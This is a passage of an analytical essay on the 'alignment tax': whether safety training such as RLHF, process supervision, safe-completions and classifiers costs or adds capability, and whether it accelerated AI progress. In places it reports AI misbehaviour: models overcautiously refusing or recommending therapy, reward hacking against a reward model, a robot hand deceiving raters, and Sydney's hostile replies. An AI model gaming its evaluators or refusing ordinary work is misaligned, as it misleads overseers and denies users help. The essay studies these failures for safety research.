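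This can't be the whole explanation, because the single-goal data did contain those comparisons, one goal at a time, and training on safety and then helpfulness produced no clear joint gain either. These models may be too small to carry out the careful strategy reliably, or the training method may favour simple habits such as always asking the user before acting. Before safety training, one model guessed a dose in response to the metformin request, scoring 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Afterwards, it asked the user for the dose and scored 2 and 3.

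Plaut leaves the cause open, and the evidence covers only one benchmark, one training method and four models well behind the best. But it does show that safety and helpfulness can be tightly correlated even when the tasks allow a model to be both safe and helpful. A similar correlation in another study might reflect a real limit, or only the limits of the method that produced it.

### A rate that research can change

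The alignment tax can be reduced, which is Christiano's second response to it. Its size has already varied with the training data, the method, the test and the user's language, and Sun and colleagues cut it by more than half by changing how each training step works. The word "tax" encourages people to overlook this and think of alignment as a fixed charge that responsible developers pay and others dodge, because taxpayers usually can't change the rate.

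Since the rate can change, a lab can use compute now to lower it for later models. Suppose that safety training takes 10 units of compute per model, and that a research project using 15 units would halve this. The project saves 5 units per model, so after three models it has saved as much compute as it used. A lab that looked only at the first model would see safety work using 20 units instead of 10 and conclude that safety now required more compute.

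Research may not keep lowering the rate, though. Leike warned that techniques that work on today's models will eventually stop working on more capable ones, especially once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate. If the lab in the example needs a new technique after two models, it has spent 15 units to save 10.

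## How training on human feedback made models more useful

People who argue that safety work can make AI more capable usually start with RLHF. Researchers developed it to get models to do what people want, and leading developers soon adopted it because it made their products better. If any safety work has improved capabilities enough to make up for the resources it used, RLHF probably has. But RLHF trains a model for several things at once, and it isn't obvious that the safety part is what made models more useful.

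### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word on web pages, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories. That was a sensible prediction, because a page that starts with one writing exercise often continues with others, but it didn't help a user who wanted a story.

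RLHF corrects this in three steps, which Ouyang and colleagues used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. First, people write good answers to prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and the model learns to imitate them.

Next, the model writes several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and people known as labellers rank them. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that judging an answer can be easier than demonstrating a good one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict the rankings. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y), which should be higher for answers that people like more. For each pair of answers, training tries to reduce this loss:

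loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here y₁ is the answer the labeller preferred and y₂ is the other one. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between their scores into a probability that a person would prefer y₁. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher, that probability is 88 percent and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the preferred answer 2 points lower, the probability is 12 percent and the loss is 2.13. The labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, so one ranking provided up to 36 pairs.

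In the last step, the model answers another set of about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training maximises this quantity:

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ) ] + γ × average of log p(t)

In this formula, p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under the model from the first step, and t is a piece of ordinary pretraining text. The β term penalizes drifting from the first-step model. If the model in training is ten times as likely as the first-step model to give an answer, the logarithm of that ratio is about 2.3, so with β set at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points of reward. The γ term keeps training the model to predict ordinary text, so that it forgets less of what it learned in pretraining.

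The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model trained too hard against it can learn to produce answers that score well without being better. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported signs of this. They split their data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a language model against only one of them. The two reward models gave it similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave it higher scores than the other.

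### InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write, rank and judge answers. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. Giving GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt with a few examples reduced this to 71 percent. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

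For the 175-billion-parameter model, this training took less than 2 percent as much compute as pretraining. Training on the demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a quadrillion operations a second.) Leike's estimate of 5 to 20 percent is higher, probably because it also covers researchers' time and labellers' pay.

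Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing more in aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks. In the notation of the first section, this is the strong claim that h′ exceeds f′, meaning that a unit of safety work adds more capability than a unit of capability work. Their results support this claim for the first units of safety work, but don't show that the next unit would do as well at a lab that already trains every model this way.

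Results on public tests of language ability were less favourable. After reinforcement learning without pretraining text, the model did worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. Mixing in pretraining text reduced all of these losses and lifted the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, but the model still did worse than GPT-3 on the other tests. A stronger drift penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores.

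InstructGPT therefore had a positive alignment tax on several public tests and a negative one on customers' requests. Ouyang and colleagues argue that customers' requests are the better measure. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent of those requests, while classification and question answering, which dominate public tests, made up only about 18 percent. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public test tasks, but this evidently didn't produce a model that people wanted to use. Against a common baseline, InstructGPT won 73 percent of comparisons, while the FLAN model won about 30 percent and the T0 model about 27 percent.

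### A tax on small models and a bonus for large ones

Bai and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, to be helpful and harmless. To provide data on helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with writing, questions or plans and chose the better of two replies. To provide data on harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and chose the more harmful reply of two.

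After training on human feedback, small models scored much lower on tests of general ability, which Bai and colleagues call a severe "alignment tax". The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than before on every test except a trivia quiz, an improvement they call an "alignment bonus". Large models already specialised in Python code also became better at programming, although the human feedback contained almost no code.

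RLHF may have lowered small models' scores partly because of the training data. The crowdworkers had mostly talked to models with 52 billion parameters, so a small model had to learn from comparisons between answers it would rarely have written. For large models, RLHF improved results when the prompt contained no worked examples, but made no difference overall when it contained a few. On the programming test, the original code model with a suitable prompt did slightly better than the model trained with RLHF.

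Bai and colleagues also measured a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. A model trained on both kinds of data could learn both, and larger models did this more easily. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 percent in a reward model with 13 million parameters but only 1.5 percent in one with 52 billion. Larger models may be better at telling which requests call for caution.

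The assistants showed the same conflict. Early in the project, many of them gave exaggerated responses to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this partly to how they had collected the data. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful reply, so the models learned what to avoid but had no examples of very good replies to harmful requests. The models easily learned to say "I can't answer that", which was hard to improve on. The team partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts, but still expected some of the conflict to be real.

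### What grew

These results show that RLHF made large models more useful, but not whether safety contributed, because "human feedback" covers both requests to be helpful and requests to avoid harm.

Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user when training InstructGPT, but told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The model usually followed instructions even when that could cause harm. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. All three toxicity results are consistent with the model having become better at following instructions.

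Some of the improvement does count as safety. On tasks where the answer should use only the information in the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. A summary without invented facts is both safer and more useful, so in cases like this the training improved safety and usefulness together.

Much of the gain in usefulness seems to have come from making existing abilities easier to reach. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 what a certain list in a piece of code was for, it replied with multiple-choice options, but on repeated attempts it answered the question about half the time. Bai and colleagues' finding that worked examples erased the bonus suggests the same thing. They asked whether RLHF teaches new skills or only focuses a model on some of its existing behaviour, but didn't settle the question. In either case,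 a customer who can now get a straight answer has gained a capability.

Comparing a model trained to be helpful and harmless with one trained only to be helpful shows how much the safety training reduces usefulness. Suppose a model scores 50 for usefulness before RLHF, 80 after RLHF for helpfulness alone, and 76 after RLHF for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Training for both raises the score by 26 points, but the model is 4 points less useful than it would be with helpfulness training alone. Someone who quotes only the 26-point gain could conclude that safety training doesn't reduce usefulness, when the gain from helpfulness training has outweighed the loss.

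The numbers are invented, but Bai and colleagues found the same order. When crowdworkers judged only helpfulness, they preferred models trained only for helpfulness to models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the added harmlessness training made models far harder to provoke into harmful behaviour.

### The case for a negative alignment tax

In 2024, AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, built a general thesis on results like these. *The case for a negative alignment tax* begins with a survey of over a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 65 percent disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals, and about 70 percent disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capability work than the survey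 found. This suggests that alignment researchers attribute the fixed-pie assumption to one another more often than they hold it, though a survey of opinion can't measure the size of the alignment tax.

The post's main argument goes roughly like this:

1. Commercial pressure will keep driving developers towards more powerful AI, whether anyone likes it or not.
2. Under this pressure, developers will adopt a safety technique that makes their systems more capable, even if they don't care about safety.
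3. Some alignment techniques do make systems more capable, and researchers can find more of them.
4. Researchers should therefore look for such techniques, because a negative tax would draw developers away from capable but unsafe systems more strongly than a tax of zero.

RLHF is the post's main evidence for the second and third claims. Labs that seem to care little about alignment use it anyway, and GPT-4 is both more useful and better aligned than the version without RLHF. AE Studio argues that the right techniques can shift the whole tradeoff curve, which the first section called pushing the frontier outward, but doesn't claim that all tradeoffs will disappear. It also calls the idea fairly speculative, says that robust techniques of this kind don't yet exist, and warns against passing off capability work as safety work.

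One reader of the post objected that a technique can be useful even if using it for safety hurts performance. For example, an agent might think through the consequences of each action before taking it. Checking whether the action will work makes the agent more capable. Also checking whether the action is ethical takes slightly longer, so the ethical check has a small positive tax. The reader expected RLHF to be similar, and thought that a model whose raters rewarded only helpfulness would be at least as capable as one whose raters also rewarded safety.

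AE Studio replied that some techniques can serve either purpose, while others inherently improve both, and it put RLHF in the second group. It added that GPT-4 differs from its untuned version in far more than what it refuses to say. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the objection, because Bai and colleagues trained models for helpfulness alone and people found them more helpful.

Another reader raised opportunity cost. If a lab knows a cheaper way to gain capability, the money it spends on alignment has a positive tax even when the alignment work also produces some capability. Suppose $1 million of alignment work raises a model's score by 3 points, and the same money spent on a longer training run would have raised it by 5. The lab has given up 2 points even though the score went up.

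AE Studio answered that some alignment techniques may be the most efficient way to improve certain capabilities. InstructGPT seems to be an example. But its training was probably so efficient because GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, and a lab can get that gain only once per model.

A third reader accepted that alignment work might make AI more useful on average, but pointed out that the easiest dangerous system could still be easier to build than the easiest safe one. Suppose a dangerous but very powerful system needs 100 units of work and a safe one needs 130. An alignment technique that also improves capability might reduce these to 80 and 110. The alignment tax is then negative when measured by average usefulness, but the safe system still takes 30 units more work, and both systems are closer to being built. The reader thought it far too hasty to call this optimistic.

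AE Studio agreed, and said it was interested in techniques powerful enough to move developers towards the safe system. This claim is much narrower than the one its main example, RLHF, supports. InstructGPT became more useful while still obeying harmful requests, so a developer could get the benefit of RLHF without much of the safety.

A related objection is that an agent must do worse at its own goal if it also has to serve someone else's. Judd Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive, replied that this is a reason to build other agents' interests into the agent's own goals. AE Studio suspects that such an agent might be more capable, since many social skills may depend on caring about others. Building in those interests would remove the conflict inside the agent. But when its interests and other people's diverge, the agent will still pass up gains that a selfish rival would take, and it would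 have to cooperate well enough to make up for the loss.

The most serious objection is that RLHF hides failures. It trains a model to avoid answers that people recognise as bad, which leaves the bad answers that they don't recognise. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained with human feedback to grasp an object. The people judging it saw only flat images, so it learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of towards the object. They also cite a study in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

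If raters make mistakes like these, preference scores exaggerate the bonus. A model that sounds more confident when it is wrong may win more comparisons, and a researcher who trusted those comparisons would report a gain in both usefulness and alignment when neither had improved. Bai and colleagues similarly worried that their own models might be aligned only "on the surface".

AE Studio concedes that RLHF is imperfect and probably won't scale to much stronger systems. It still rejects the claim that RLHF makes alignment worse, arguing that without any such technique, current models would tell anyone who asked how to build a bomb. This is a good reply about harm that people can recognise, but the objection is mainly about harm that they can't, so neither customer ratings nor refusal rates can settle it.

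AE Studio returned to the subject in 2025 with *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, which lists ten papers as examples of alignment improving performance. How many of them support the claim depends on what counts as alignment. One, on the model averaging of Lin and colleagues, describes a method that reduced the alignment tax without eliminating it. Another has a model generate, combine and refine candidate answers to planning problems, which looks like ordinary capability research. Broad definitions make it easy to include such work. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a similar list that calls RLHF the most prominent example, counts making AI systems "reliable" as alignment work, and almost any improvement makes a model more reliable at something. A commenter on AE Studio's second post worried that companies could use this ambiguity to collect alignment subsidies for capability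 research.

### Rewarding each step

OpenAI used the phrase "negative alignment tax" more than a year before AE Studio's first post. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compares two ways of training a reward model for mathematics. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step of the reasoning.

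In the experiment, a model wrote many solutions to each problem from MATH, a set of competition math problems, and each reward model picked the one it ranked highest. The process-supervised reward model picked a correct solution more often, and its lead grew with more candidates. *TextualVerifier* (2025) gives that reward model's accuracy as 78.2 percent. OpenAI argued that process supervision is also safer, because it rewards reasoning that people have approved and can follow. Outcome supervision can reward a model that makes two mistakes and happens to reach the right number.

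Process supervision is a better example than RLHF in one respect, because checking each step is supposed to make the model safer and also improved its results. But the experiment measured only mathematical accuracy, so the safety benefit was argued for but not tested. Process supervision also needs feedback on every step, while outcome supervision, the method it was compared with, needs only one check of the answer. The development tax may well have been positive, even though the performance tax was negative. OpenAI said it didn't know how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

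OpenAI hoped that the negative tax would encourage developers to adopt process supervision, which makes this a small test of AE Studio's second claim. The result so far is discouraging. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still relies on outcome rewards and that scores for individual steps are often noisy. AE Studio's first post treated o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, as the strongest evidence for process supervision, but OpenAI had not disclosed whether it trained o1 that way. Developers may choose a technique that is simpler to run over one that did better in a published comparison.

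This could change if step labels become more reliable. *LeanPRM* (2026) bases its supervision of mathematical proofs on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each proof, but no such checker exists for most of what people want from a safe model.

### Safe answers instead of refusals

Bai and colleagues had wanted a model, nicknamed the "hostage negotiator", that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do something similar.

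Earlier OpenAI models learned to answer a request fully if they judged it acceptable and to refuse it otherwise, which made them sensitive to wording. One of them, o3, gave full technical details when a user asked in neutral terms how to set off fireworks material from a distance, but refused to give the same details when the wording was slightly more suspicious. The new method evaluates the answer instead of the request. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a helpfulness score (h) and a safety score (s), both between 0 and 1, and the reward is h × s.

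Some invented scores for a dangerous request show how this works.

| Answer | h | s | h × s | h + s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| General safety information and legal alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

If the reward were the sum of the two scores, the dangerous answer would get almost as much as the refusal. With the product, the dangerous answer gets zero and the refusal gets little more. *LeanPRM* uses a product for a similar reason. When a proof contains an error, the reward is the share of correct steps the model labels correct times the share of incorrect steps it labels incorrect, so a model that gives every step the same label gets zero. Plaut's joint training of agents instead selected examples by the average of safety and helpfulness, which has the same weakness as a sum.

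Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared the versions' answers to 2,000 real prompts related to illicit behaviour. They rated 90 percent of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87 percent for the old version, which was trained to refuse. The share they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the new version. They found the new version more helpful 53 percent of the time and the old one 30 percent, with the rest ties.

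An AI grader produced similar results on about 9,000 prompts covering more kinds of harm. Safety improved on requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and stayed about the same on clearly innocent or clearly malicious ones. It declined slightly in only one category, malicious requests for help with illicit activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly less severe.

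Part of the gain in helpfulness comes from how the grader defined it. A flat refusal got 1 point out of 4, general safety advice got 2, and a suitable alternative could get 3. The new training rewards models for offering this kind of advice. On malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than a point even though the user still didn't get what they had asked for. The human reviewers' preference is stronger evidence, because they used their own judgement of what was helpful.

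This experiment shows that refusal training had left the model inside the tradeoff frontier, where it could become more helpful without becoming less safe. It can't show that the alignment tax is negative, because it compares two safety methods, and a version with no safety training might have been more helpful than both. Other researchers are looking for similar gains. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that moves beyond bare refusals, and adds its own method, in which the model still refuses the same requests but gives explanations and constructive alternatives.

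### A safeguard that became cheaper

A safeguard can change the tradeoff without improving the model. Anthropic protects its Claude models with classifiers, separate systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous content. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version increased compute costs by 23.7 percent and led Claude to refuse an extra 0.38 percent of harmless requests. The version Anthropic described in 2026 adds about 1 percent to compute costs and refuses 0.05 percent of harmless requests.

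Anthropic first built a more accurate classifier that reads the user's message and Claude's reply together, which raised compute by 50 percent. It then added a lighter first check that screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to the accurate classifier. The first check can be overcautious because a false alarm leads to a second look instead of a refusal. Finally, Anthropic built the first check from calculations that Claude already performs while writing its reply, so it needs almost no extra compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that the resulting system uses one fortieth of the compute needed to run the accurate classifier on everything. If the 50 percent is relative to running the model alone, a fortieth of it is 1.25 percent, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of about 1 percent.

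AE Studio compares alignment to solar power, which fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30 and is now cheaper than fossil fuels in many regions. The classifiers match that fall in price better than RLHF does, because research made a safety measure much cheaper without changing its purpose. But a model with classifiers can't easily become cheaper than the alternative, as solar power did, because the alternative is the same model without them. Better engineering can bring the classifiers' running cost close to zero, but their tax could become negative only if they let Anthropic sell a model that customers or regulators would otherwise reject.

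## Whether useful safety work speeds up dangerous AI

If a safeguard lets a company sell a model that it otherwise couldn't, the company will probably spend some of the revenue on building a stronger model. For this reason, some people who worry about AI don't celebrate when safety work makes AI more useful. Their objection goes roughly like this:

1. Safety work such as RLHF makes AI more useful.
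2. More useful AI attracts more money and talent.
3. The money and talent bring forward the date when someone builds a dangerous system.
4. Researchers then have less time to solve the problems that RLHF leaves open.

The worry extends beyond techniques to the people who care about safety. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asks readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists belonging to one "fossil fuel community" and going to the same parties. He says AI safety works like this because people worried about safety helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies.

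### From investment to weeks

In early 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Paul Christiano published a defence of his earlier work on RLHF at the company. He expected safety research to cause only a small part of progress in capability, since few people do it and they aren't trying to speed things up. In a footnote added much later, he made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3 percent of three years is a little over three days.

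Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the effect was much larger. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. Habryka attributed most of this to RLHF, seeing it as the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

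To defend the figure, Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion. Habryka also guessed that investment might vary by 50 percent from year to year, with half of that variation depending on which products became popular. Products would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20 percent of that. Habryka raised the $10 billion guess by half after the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

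Christiano first called the $10 billion unreasonable but largely accepted it once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. Under that definition, $10 billion was an increase of only 2 to 5 percent. He guessed this would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, one or two weeks closer. If the increase lasted only a year, he guessed less than a week. If progress were proportional to spending, an extra 5 percent for a year would save 2.6 weeks. Christiano's figure is lower partly because returns diminish and money can't quickly produce experienced researchers.

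Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka expected the new money to go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does, making each dollar three to five times as effective. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by this gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka added the rest because ChatGPT might have made the race between companies much worse, and because new investment was likely to attract more.

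| What the guess covers | Whose guess | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work, 2017–2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| 2 to 5 percent more investment | Christiano | 1–2 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |

All of these figures are guesses, and they are sensitive to the assumed total investment. One reader thought Habryka's total was far too high and guessed that the major companies were investing about $50 billion combined. Ten billion dollars would be 20 percent of that, or 8 to 10 weeks at Christiano's conversion rate. But Habryka found $10 billion plausible partly because the assumed total was so large, so a smaller total might also mean a smaller effect.

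The two disagreed even more about RLHF than about ChatGPT. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would be 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought OpenAI could have had nearly the same success without it, so in his view RLHF's share was close to zero.

### ChatGPT without RLHF

Christiano's alternative was supervised training, in which a model only learns to imitate good conversations. He attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its chat format, its ease of use and the public's failure to notice how much models had improved since GPT-3. He argued that people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, so on this view ChatGPT only brought the boom forward by a few months.

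Some evidence supports Christiano. For most of 2022, OpenAI had been selling programmers models that followed instructions, without a public response anything like ChatGPT's. In comparisons Christiano had seen between two of these models, text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, was only modestly better than text-davinci-002, which had supervised training. However, OpenAI may have changed other things between the two, and one user who had tested text-davinci-002 found ChatGPT much better at conversation.

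Habryka's best evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as "Sydney", which began giving some users hostile and bizarre replies in February 2023. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, the next best method had produced a chatbot that wasn't commercially viable. Comparisons of average quality could easily fail to show this, because a company selling a chatbot cares a great deal about its worst replies.

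Another reader thought that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Sydney also searched the web, where some users planted text to provoke it. One chatbot, whose training we can only guess at, can't settle the question. But if Habryka was right, ChatGPT succeeded partly because RLHF suppressed bad behaviour, and suppressing bad behaviour is the part of RLHF that most resembles safety work. Safety and capability would then have been complements, which is what worries people who make the objection.

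Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, sides with Habryka in *What just happened?* (2026). He cites Sydney and the finding by Ouyang and colleagues that people preferred a small InstructGPT model to one a hundred times larger. Ngo says the larger model had supervised training, but the published comparison was with ordinary GPT-3. That comparison shows the combined effect of demonstrations and RLHF, so it doesn't count against Christiano.

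Ngo's history of ChatGPT is better evidence that safety work sped up AI, though not that RLHF in particular did. ChatGPT's direct predecessor was WebGPT, a model that could browse the web. Some people at OpenAI considered WebGPT an alignment project because they thought a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several alignment researchers worked on it. Ngo says ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, had also pushed to build larger models, partly because he thought alignment research needed them. Christiano partly agrees, and thought the main case for harm was that safety-minded people had helped to train language models at all.

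### Would someone else have done it?

Christiano thought that RLHF was bound to be developed eventually. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT and would have used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka found this example unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. A lab with no ties to the safety community would have been a better example. Anthropic had its own RLHF team, but many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

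Ngo makes a similar complaint about the launch of ChatGPT. The other people most likely to have launched something like it were also alignment researchers, who justified their own work by saying that someone else would do it.

Suppose three labs could launch a chatbot in January, February and March, and no other lab could do so until the following January. If only the first lab holds back, the earliest launch slips by a month. If only the second or third holds back, the earliest launch is still in January. Each lab can truthfully say that its own restraint would achieve little, but if all three held back, the earliest launch would slip by a year.

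If someone else would have done the work anyway, its benefits are smaller, as well as its harm. If RLHF would have arrived a year later without Christiano, his work brought both the benefits and the harm forward by a year. One reader concluded that this would make the work neutral. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters, and that this is the main effect of most scientific work. That seems right, but then he can't dismiss the harm as inevitable while counting the benefits in full.

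### Is earlier worse?

Christiano also doubted that delay was worth much, because it can create an overhang, unused potential that someone can later exploit quickly. In his view, people would underestimate AI for longer without RLHF, and progress would then jump once they realised their mistake. He would rather the first training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, since spending that starts low can grow faster later.

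He expected these effects to cancel most of the benefit of slowing down. If avoiding RLHF delayed powerful AI by ten weeks and faster progress later made up eight of them, the net delay would be two weeks. Change would also be more abrupt just when people most needed time to react.

Ngo thinks this reasoning is far too convenient. On the simplest model of progress, doing something earlier lets people do more later. Christiano himself has argued that AI will gradually speed up AI research, which would make early gains compound. An overhang argument for speeding up one input also works only if some other input holds progress back later. People concerned about safety have used such arguments to defend faster progress in algorithms, investment and public understanding, which leaves few inputs that could slow progress later.

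The supply of chips was the main remaining candidate for a limit on AI progress. Ngo doubts that it will be one, because AI has attracted so much capital. AI investment accounted for 39 percent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. But Christiano also wanted heavy spending now, because it leaves less room for a sudden increase later, so the figure doesn't show which of them is right. Ngo doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad overall.

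The outcome also depends on who builds superintelligence first. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asks whether it would be better coming from OpenAI in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048, using hypothetical dates. Pressure from the safety community would mostly slow the companies that listen to it, so a delay might mean that a less careful developer gets there first. A four-year delay may not be worth that risk, but Alexander suggests that a thirty-year delay might be, if alignment methods became so good by then that even sceptics would use them.

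### The time that remains

The objection can itself rest on a fixed-pie error, the assumption that the remaining time is a fixed stock that only capability work uses up. Governments or companies might add to that time by agreeing to slow down. A week also matters more when people do more safety work in it. Christiano argued that getting a ChatGPT-style awakening a week earlier did not do major harm, because the world of 2018 was doing so little to reduce risk each week. His argument holds if the lost week comes from the quiet period before the boom. If extra investment also shortens the period after the boom, it removes weeks when far more people are working on the problem.

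An invented example shows how to count both time and safety work. Suppose a dangerous system arrives when capability reaches 100 points, and safety must also reach 100 by then. Capability is now at 60 and grows by 8 points a year, so five years remain. Safety is at 20 and grows by 12 points a year, so it will reach only 80. Project A would immediately add 10 points to each, while Project B would add 10 to safety and 2 to capability.

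| | Capability now | Safety now | Years left | Safety at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 60 | 20 | 5 | 80 |
| Project A | 70 | 30 | 3.75 | 75 |
| Project B | 62 | 30 | 4.75 | 87 |

Project A increases both safety and capability, yet leaves the world less prepared. Each point of capability shortens the remaining time by an eighth of a year, during which safety would have risen by 1.5 points. A project therefore helps only if it adds more than 1.5 points of safety for each point of capability. Someone who looked only at the remaining time would also reject Project B, because it shortens that time by three months.

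Project B is an example of differential progress, which means advancing safety faster than dangerous capability, whatever happens to the total. The idea resembles the philosopher Nick Bostrom's differential technological development. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes Bostrom's recommendation to slow harmful technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce threats to humanity's existence.

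Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, accepts only half of this. He thinks nobody can stop AI progress, but that people can change the order in which they build things: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." People who can't stop progress may still affect its speed, and even Christiano, whose estimates are small, assumes some effect. If there were none, advancing capabilities would do no harm, and even Project A would be worthwhile.

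The example also assumes that safety keeps growing by 12 points a year. Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen once models are much closer to being dangerous, because researchers can then study problems such as deception directly. If Project A's more capable models raised the growth of safety from 12 points a year to 14, safety would reach 82.5 instead of 75, and Project A would be better than no project. Bai and colleagues gave some support for Christiano's view when they found that alignment training hurt small models and helped large ones, so researchers who had studied only small models would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

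Christiano had expected methods more advanced than RLHF, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than those methods turned out to need. The argument against his work that he found most compelling was that researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on things that small models could already do.

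In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) make a more general version of this argument. They say that many neglected safety problems don't require better models, and that for the rest, safety researchers can wait for others to advance capabilities and then use the results. This seems a strong reply, because needing capable models is a reason to seek access to them rather than to help build them. In practice, though, a researcher may have to join an AI company to get that access.

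### Capability externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika also proposed a way to tell projects like A and B apart. They call increases in general capability that are a side effect of safety research "capabilities externalities". One of their examples is training on users' preferences, because users prefer smarter models. Another is work on truthfulness, because one way to make a model more truthful is to make it more accurate. They suggest focusing instead on honesty and on calibration, which means matching a model's confidence to how often it is right.

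Advances in general capability can also improve safety. A model that understands the world better may cause fewer accidents, so its safety score can rise just because it has become more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore recommend measuring both safety and general capability, and asking whether safety improved more than it would have by default.

They illustrate this with anomaly detection, the ability to notice inputs unlike anything in the training data. Image models usually get better at it as they become more accurate. Suppose each extra point of accuracy normally comes with 2 extra points of anomaly detection. A method that adds 3 points of accuracy and 6 of detection makes the model no safer than ordinary progress would. If the method adds 10 points of detection instead, 4 of them are beyond what the accuracy gain would normally bring.

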